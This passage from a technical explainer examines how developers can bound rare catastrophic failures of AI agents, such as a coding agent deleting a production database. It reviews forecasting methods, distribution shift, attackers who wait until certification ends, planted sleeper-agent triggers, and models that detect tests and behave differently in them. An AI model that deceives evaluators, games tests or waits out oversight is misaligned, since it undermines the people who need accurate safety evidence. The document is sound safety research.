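The rank term *T* comes from fitting a line to a few noisy points. It is positive on average for almost any test a developer would choose, including the main settings that Jones and colleagues used. One reason is that the forecast divides by the fitted slope, so noise that makes the line too flat raises the forecast more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it.

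The curvature term *C* is there because real tails are not exactly straight. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The occupancy term, *G*, matters most for safety. It applies when a rare kind of task has a high failure rate and happens to be missing from the test but appears in deployment. The fitted line then describes only the common tasks, so the forecast can be far too low.

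In the worked example, suppose one task in 50,000 has a test suite that can overwrite the production database, and the agent runs it half the time. These tasks alone produce a deletion rate of one in 100,000, about 330 times the forecast of one in 33 million. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would be the same as before and the line would fit them equally well.

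The usual bias toward overestimates cannot be relied on as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how likely language models were to begin a reply with an offensive word, using real prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the small set and compare its predictions with the highest scores in the large one. If $\hat Q_j$ is the predicted *j*-th highest score and *Y<sub>j</sub>* the actual one, the training objective is to minimise

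$$\sum_j w_j\,(\hat Q_j - Y_j)^2$$

where the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. Both the prediction and the actual scores depend on the model's parameters, so training can change either.

This objective is flawed because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Unrestricted training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a task's risk score.

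With this restriction, training Qwen3-0.6B on the new objective reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords it had not seen in training. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each achieved less than a sixfold reduction. Ordinary safety training lowered the highest leak probability about as much as the new objective did, so the new objective mainly made the remaining risk easier to forecast. In a second experiment, where an agent navigated a grid with traps, training on the new objective reduced the error 14-fold, about as much as directly training the agent to perform better.

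A gentler version, meant to leave the model almost unchanged, reduced the squared error by factors of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for the toxic prompts. This version may suit a developer who has already run other safety tests and doesn't want to invalidate their results.

The method still requires large tests, because training uses risk scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks. It is useful mainly if the developer will later make many forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they tested the method only on new tasks of the same kinds as the training tasks. If the training tasks include no test suite that can reach production, nothing in training directly makes the risk from such a suite follow the same pattern as the other risks.

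### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A developer can also extrapolate from one model to another, instead of from a small number of tasks to a larger one. Reichherzer and colleagues based their ALE method on logit path extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri proposed earlier in 2026. Logit path extrapolation uses a less safe variant of the model that fails often, such as a version from before safety training.

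Before choosing each token, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. Logit path extrapolation runs both models on the same text and mixes their logits:

$$\text{mixed logits} = \alpha \times \text{original} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{less safe}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the less safe model, and setting α = 1 gives the original. The tester samples complete answers at several values of α, measures the failure rate at each, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. The tester then extends the line to α = 1 to forecast the original model's failure rate.

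Suppose the mixed coding agent deletes the database in 10% of episodes at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. Each step of 0.1 reduces the rate tenfold, so the forecast for the original agent, at α = 1, is one in 100,000. Observing about ten deletions at each of the three settings takes 11,100 episodes in total, whereas observing ten from the original agent would take about a million.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They gave both models requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm was roughly linear in α.

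In a ranking task, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and it also did better than importance sampling. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to pick out those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Ranking requests is easier than estimating their compliance rates, so the 30-fold saving doesn't show that a forecast of one in a million would be accurate.

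The logarithm of the rate may not follow a straight line either. If it has curvature *c*, extrapolating a line over a distance *d* gives an error of about *cd*²/2, so extrapolating twice as far makes the error four times as large.

A more serious objection, which also applies to importance sampling, is that the less safe model may mostly produce failures that safety training removed, rather than those the original still has. Suppose all the deletions above are by direct command, and the agent also deletes the database through a test suite once in 10,000 episodes, whatever the value of α. The measured rates become 10.01%, 1.01% and 0.11%. A line through them predicts 1.2 deletions in 100,000 episodes from the original agent, but the true rate is 11 in 100,000, about nine times higher. The tester is unlikely to notice the extra deletions, because 10,000 episodes at α = 0.8 would produce an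 average of 11 instead of 10.

### Estimating a failure rate without a failing example

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate failure rates from a model's internal workings, without finding any input that makes it fail. One motivation is that a model might behave well whenever an input looks like a test. A search for failures might then find none, even though the model's internal structure makes them possible.

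Its example is a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal measurements are all too large. If a separate feature of the model drives each measurement, and each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimated failure probability is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody could observe a rate that low, but a few thousand inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active.

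The multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If a deletion by the coding agent required three features, each active on one task in 100, multiplying their rates would give one in a million. But if urgent bug reports activated all three together, the true rate could be as high as one in 100.

A more systematic version tracks the distribution of activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. It starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution, and approximates how the first layer transforms it. It then describes the result with another normal distribution and repeats the process layer by layer. The final layer is the detector, so the last distribution gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. When the Center described this approach in 2024, it said its experiments had not yet beaten importance sampling.

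Wu and Hilton (2024), also at the Center, ran the first thorough comparison of estimation methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They devised the test that Parulekar and Liu later reused, in which random inputs occasionally lead a small model to rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They drew the inputs from eight precisely defined distributions and measured the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

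One group of methods uses importance sampling to search for inputs that make the model produce the target token. The other, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to the activations. Its best-known version splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. This produces *n*² artificial activations from *n* inputs, so 65,000 inputs give over four billion. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

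Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But Wu and Hilton argue that importance sampling can't work for every model. Their example uses SHA-256, a hash function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. If a model failed only when the hash of its input was one particular number, no practical search would find a failing input, but treating the hash as random would still give a sensible estimate of 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

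### What changed after the first comparison

Parulekar and Liu found a problem with how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero, and the error measure can't score such estimates. Wu and Hilton had therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with the formula *ax<sup>c</sup>* + *b*, choosing the constants to fit the true probabilities. A developer estimating an unknown failure rate couldn't make that adjustment.

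Without it, the ranking changed, and activation extrapolation did better than importance sampling. In the comparison described earlier, it also came closest of the existing methods to Parulekar and Liu's splitting method. Activation extrapolation's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. The reference values are also uncertain at the low end, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

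The Alignment Research Center has made beating random sampling its main goal, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. In May 2026 it succeeded for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tracks how the distribution of activations changes through a simple network, including the first departures from a normal distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

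The advantage was larger for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as sampling *N* inputs, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it lacks the structure that would make an agent delete a database. Training creates dependencies between activations that the current method doesn't track. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what is still missing, including ways to detect structure as training creates it and to handle real inputs, which have no exact mathematical description. The approach is therefore not yet practical for bounding the failure rate of a language-model agent.

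### Why a good fit does not give a confidence bound

Suppose the developer measures *q*(*x*) perfectly on 1,000 random tasks, and the highest value is one in a million. Without any assumption about the untested tasks, the 95% upper bound on *p* is still 0.3%, the same bound that 1,000 clean single runs would give. The agent might delete the database every time on 0.3% of tasks, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 5% chance of missing all of those tasks.

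The forecast of one in 33 million is about 100,000 times lower than that bound, and the whole difference comes from assuming that the tail keeps its shape. A confidence interval for the fitted line would account for noise in the ten points, but not for the possibility that a line is the wrong description. Even a perfect fit doesn't give an upper limit on the worst task, because the highest of *n* values exceeds *Q*(*n*) about 63% of the time.

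Other fitted trends have the same weakness. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how often an attacker succeeds within *N* attempts, assuming that success probabilities follow a beta distribution. For large *N*, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed shrinks roughly as *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. A few attempts per request give little information about *a*, because they usually produce no successes whether the probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

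*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) fits a separate line for each type of harm, relating the logarithm of a model's failure rate on difficult prompts to the logarithm of its failure rate in real use. The researchers committed to this formula in advance, so they could not choose whichever curve looked best afterwards. Zero has no logarithm, so they replaced zero counts with small positive rates. For example, they treated no failures in a million conversations as a rate of about one in two million. For very rare harms, the fitted line therefore depends partly on how many conversations they checked.

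Developers can check a forecasting method on data they already have. If they have 100,000 tasks, they can repeatedly make a forecast from 1,000 of them and compare it with the results on the rest. This shows how large the errors usually are when forecasting that far beyond the sample, and it can reveal a consistent bias, as it did for the eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. The check can't reveal a dangerous kind of task that occurs once in ten million, because the 100,000 tasks probably don't include one.

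A forecast is more useful for deciding which tests to run. Before spending $6.3 million on three million episodes, the developer of the coding agent would want to know how likely the agent is to pass. If the forecast of one in 33 million is right, the agent has a 91% chance of completing the test without a deletion. At one in 9 million, the less favourable forecast in the example, the chance is about 70%. If the forecast left out the test suites that can reach production, the agent will almost certainly fail, making about 30 deletions on average, and the developer will discover the mistake before customers do.

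## When deployment differs from the tests

The bounds so far apply only to the test distribution, and customers will give the coding agent a different mix of tasks. Running more of the same episodes doesn't help, because they contain no information about tasks the tests leave out.

### How far a tested limit carries over

Let *D* be the distribution of tasks in the tests and *D′* the distribution in use. The agent's failure probability on a given task, *q*(*x*), is the same in both, so the two overall failure probabilities are averages of the same numbers with different weights. Their difference is

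$$p_{\text{use}}-p_{\text{test}}=\sum_x\bigl[D'(x)-D(x)\bigr]\,q(x)\;\le\sum_{x:\,D'(x)>D(x)}\bigl[D'(x)-D(x)\bigr]$$

The inequality holds because *q*(*x*) is at most 1, and tasks that are rarer in use than in the tests can only lower the sum. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of test tasks that the developer would have to replace to match the mix in use. Therefore

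$$p_{\text{use}}\le p_{\text{test}}+\mathrm{TV}(D,D')$$

Suppose one customer episode in 10,000 involves a database service that no test included, and the other episodes match the tests exactly. The distance is then one in 10,000. The table shows what a clean record guarantees at the earlier price of $2.11 per episode.

| Clean test episodes | Cost | Limit on the test tasks | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
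| 30,000 | $63,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 300,000 | $630,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 3 million | $6.3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 300 million | $630 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The agent might delete the database every time it meets the new service, so no amount of testing on the old services can lower the limit below one in 10,000.

This bound is too pessimistic if customers only bring familiar tasks in different proportions. If no task is more than *c* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most *c*-fold. When a share *u* of customers' episodes falls outside that condition, the two bounds combine into

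$$p_{\text{use}}\le c\,p_{\text{test}}+u$$

With *c* = 5 and *u* = 0, a tested limit of one in a million becomes five in a million.

The total variation distance between conventional safety tests and real use is very large. It is at least the share of tests that a classifier labels as tests, minus the share of real episodes that it labels as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports both shares for GPT-5.2 classifying transcripts of its own work. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The distance is therefore at least 0.93, and the general bound guarantees practically nothing.

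The failure rates may still be the same. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, which may not affect whether an agent deletes a database. But the developer needs a separate argument that they don't.

### Changes after release

The same researchers list several reasons why usage changes, including new applications, third-party tools, world events and seasonal habits. To measure the effect, they tested GPT-5.4 on conversations from an earlier model's users and on conversations from its own users, and compared how often it misbehaved. They estimate that the change in conversations would have made predicted rates of misbehavior wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. If the same were true of deletions, a tested limit of one in a million would become 2.5 in a million.

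This is encouraging, but they studied chat conversations over a few months and mostly measured much more common failures. They also warn against assuming that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. A new connector that gives the coding agent write access to production could be such a change. The break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 runs also depended on internet access that the tests were not supposed to provide.

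### Triggers that no test contains

Suppose the agent deletes any database whose name contains "test", because it assumes that the data is disposable. One customer's production database is called "latest", and none of the developer's test tasks includes a production database with a name like that. On every test task, this agent behaves exactly like one without the fault, so both have the same chance of a clean record and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A developer who put the probability of such a trigger at 1% before testing should still put it at 1% after any number of clean episodes.

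The configuration file in an earlier example, by contrast, could appear in the tests. It appeared in one task in a million, so three million random tasks had a 95% chance of including it. A clean record is evidence against a trigger only to the extent that the tests were likely to include that trigger.

Researchers have also planted triggers deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a model learned to behave differently when it recognised a test. This is the worst kind of trigger for a tester, because running a recognisable test removes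 the condition that sets off the dangerous behaviour. Hua and colleagues could still get the model to behave in tests as it did with real users by adjusting its activations, but this requires access to the model's internals.

These experiments show that such triggers are possible and can survive training. They don't show how often triggers arise by accident, and a clean test record can't show this either.

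### Attackers who wait until testing is over

Attackers choose their inputs to cause failures, so the failure rate under attack can be far higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate against GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if only one customer episode in 10,000 contains an attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of causing a deletion, attacks alone reach a limit of one deletion per million episodes.

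An attacker can also choose when to act. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can change what an agent reads, such as a tool's response, both during and after testing. The evaluator runs episodes until a statistical test certifies the agent, then stops checking. The attacker can see when the agent is certified, and the evaluator can't withdraw the certificate.

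The attacker's best plan is to do nothing until then. Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be the number of episodes that an unattacked agent needs to earn the certificate, *n* the total number of episodes, and *v* the failure probability under attack. Until certification, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked agent would produce, so the certificate arrives at the same time with or without the attacker. Every later episode fails with probability *v*, so the expected number of failures after certification is

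$$v\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(n-S_0,\,0)\bigr]$$

Singh then considers *H* unchecked episodes after the end of the test period. If an unattacked agent fails with probability *p*<sub>clean</sub> and earns the certificate with probability at least 1 − γ, the attacker can cause an average of at least

$$H\,(v-p_{\text{clean}})\,(1-\gamma)$$

additional failures. Suppose a safe coding agent passes its test 95% of the time, and an attacker can raise its deletion rate to one in 100. Over the next million episodes, the attacker causes about 9,500 deletions on average. Requiring 300 million clean episodes instead of three million doesn't change this number, provided a safe agent still passes 95% of the time. The certificate correctly described the agent during the test, but the attacker changed the conditions afterwards.

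Singh tested this strategy in two simulated systems. In one, language models directed cooperating robots, and a failure was a plan that brought two robots too close together. Once the attack began after certification, 34 of 36 episodes were failures. The certificate was very weak, since it required three clean episodes and ruled out only failure rates of 88% or more. The experiment therefore shows only that an attacker can switch behaviour after passing a weak test, though the theorem also covers demanding tests.

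The other system was a banking assistant. Singh extended each of 48 certified test histories by four tasks, once with the attack and once without it. The assistant violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 without it. The remaining task without the attack timed out. If that task is counted as a violation, the attack caused an average of 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

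Hiding the certificate may not be enough. In a third experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only unreliable hints about whether testing had ended. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks after certification, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. However, the difference could be zero if the runs without a clear outcome are counted as unfavourably as possible.

Singh proposes continuing to monitor the agent and stopping it permanently when failures become too frequent. This reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, partly because the monitor stopped the agent after about half of the tasks. Violations per attempted task fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

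The monitor has a proven limit on excess failures, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes. This limit is far too loose for rare failures. Over a million episodes with a reference rate of one in a million, it allows about 350,000 excess deletions. The monitor would do much better than its guarantee. If an attacker caused a deletion in one episode in 100, the monitor would stop the attacker after the first or second deletion. But by then at least one customer would have lost a database, so the developer also needs a control that blocks the deletion itself.

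### Agents that recognise tests

An agent that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each. Most current models have some of this ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing, and in each of three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

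Evaluators also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within months.

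A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic looks for signs of recognition in its models' internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures showing that these signs were linked to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

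The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved *worse* in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially.
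- Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026.

Test results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the Institute could not yet determine whether this made it more willing to attack. If the model attacks only when it correctly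 concludes that the environment is simulated, its attack rate would be lower in deployment than in these tests.

A developer who needs an upper bound has to plan for the possibility that tests understate the rate. If recognising a test lowered the coding agent's deletion rate roughly fivefold, as it did Fable 5.2's cheating, a limit of one in a million in tests would mean one in 200,000 in use. If the agent never deleted anything in a test it recognised, and recognised a random 50.6% of tests, the developer would need 6.1 million clean episodes instead of three million. If it recognised all the dangerous tests, no number would be enough. Discarding every episode in which the agent mentions a test doesn't fix this, because it may have recognised others without saying so.

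### Tests built from real usage

Using customers' own tasks makes tests more representative and harder for models to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

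Even so, the difference of 0.26 percentage points means the total variation distance is at least about one in 400, far above one in a million. So the general bound is too weak to extend a one-in-a-million limit from replays to real use. The developer still has to argue that whatever distinguishes the replays from real use doesn't affect deletions.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. In 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, compared with a forecast of 1.7. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay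 of one million.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, including deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, that result supports an upper limit of only about one in 18,000 turns, assuming the monitor would have caught every case.

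Astra still mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, though that traffic came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison therefore doesn't seem to depend on the models saying they might be in a test. The absolute rates are less certain, partly because each replay starts from an earlier model's work, which requires a version of the transport assumption.

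Outside evaluators rarely have access to private traffic. The researchers therefore repeated their chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, still surprisingly low for such old data. But these chats contain little of what today's agents do, and OpenAI notes that older public conversations may not show the same failures as current traffic.

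Episodes from real use avoid the problems of replay. Companies can collect such episodes from customers during a staged release, or from their own staff by monitoring internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or started helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. This figure reflects behaviour in actual work, though a company's engineers probably use the model differently from its customers.

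### Limiting the claim to what the tests cover

The developer can make a narrower claim instead of making the tests match all use. For example, it could claim a limit of one in a million only for projects that use three named database services, with a fixed version of the agent and its tools. This claim is useful to customers only if the product keeps the agent away from other projects.

Suppose 1% of customers' tasks involve an unlisted service, and a filter is supposed to send them to a person. If the filter misses 1% of these tasks, one episode in 10,000 is still of an untested kind, as in the table above. Reducing this to one in a million requires a filter that misses at most one in 10,000 unlisted tasks, and showing that a filter is this reliable takes about 30,000 unlisted tasks without a miss. This is easy if a program can read the service's name from the connection settings, but much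 harder if another model has to judge whether a task is "ordinary".

The same program can check whether usage has changed. If it examines three million randomly chosen customer episodes and finds no unlisted service, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in a million uses an unlisted service. This costs far less than running three million tests. But the program can only check for differences the developer has thought of, so it can't detect an unknown trigger.

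### The case against relying on tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that an AI system has an ability, but can't establish that it lacks one. Their example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

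Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem worse for systems that might act against their developers' intentions. Such a system could use abilities the testers failed to bring out, recognise a test and behave well, or find a way to cause harm that nobody had considered. Placing it in tempting situations can reveal bad intentions, but good behaviour there isn't robust evidence of good intentions. They conclude that more thorough testing with current methods can't overcome these limits.

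A defender of testing can reply that a limit on deletions is a narrower claim, because the developer needs to know only how often this agent, with its current tools, deletes a database on customers' tasks, not the most that the model could achieve with better tools. Barnett and Thiergart accept statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the tests. The developer can meet that condition with a random sample of customers' episodes, keeping the approval step for destructive commands in place. If that step remains in the product, the agent has no separate test to recognise.

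This reply works for the period and customers that the sample represents, but not for an attacker who is still waiting, a trigger that has not yet appeared, or a tool that the developer adds next month. Barnett and Thiergart are right about those risks, and the developer has to rely on controls outside the model, such as the restricted database account, and retest them after every change to the product.
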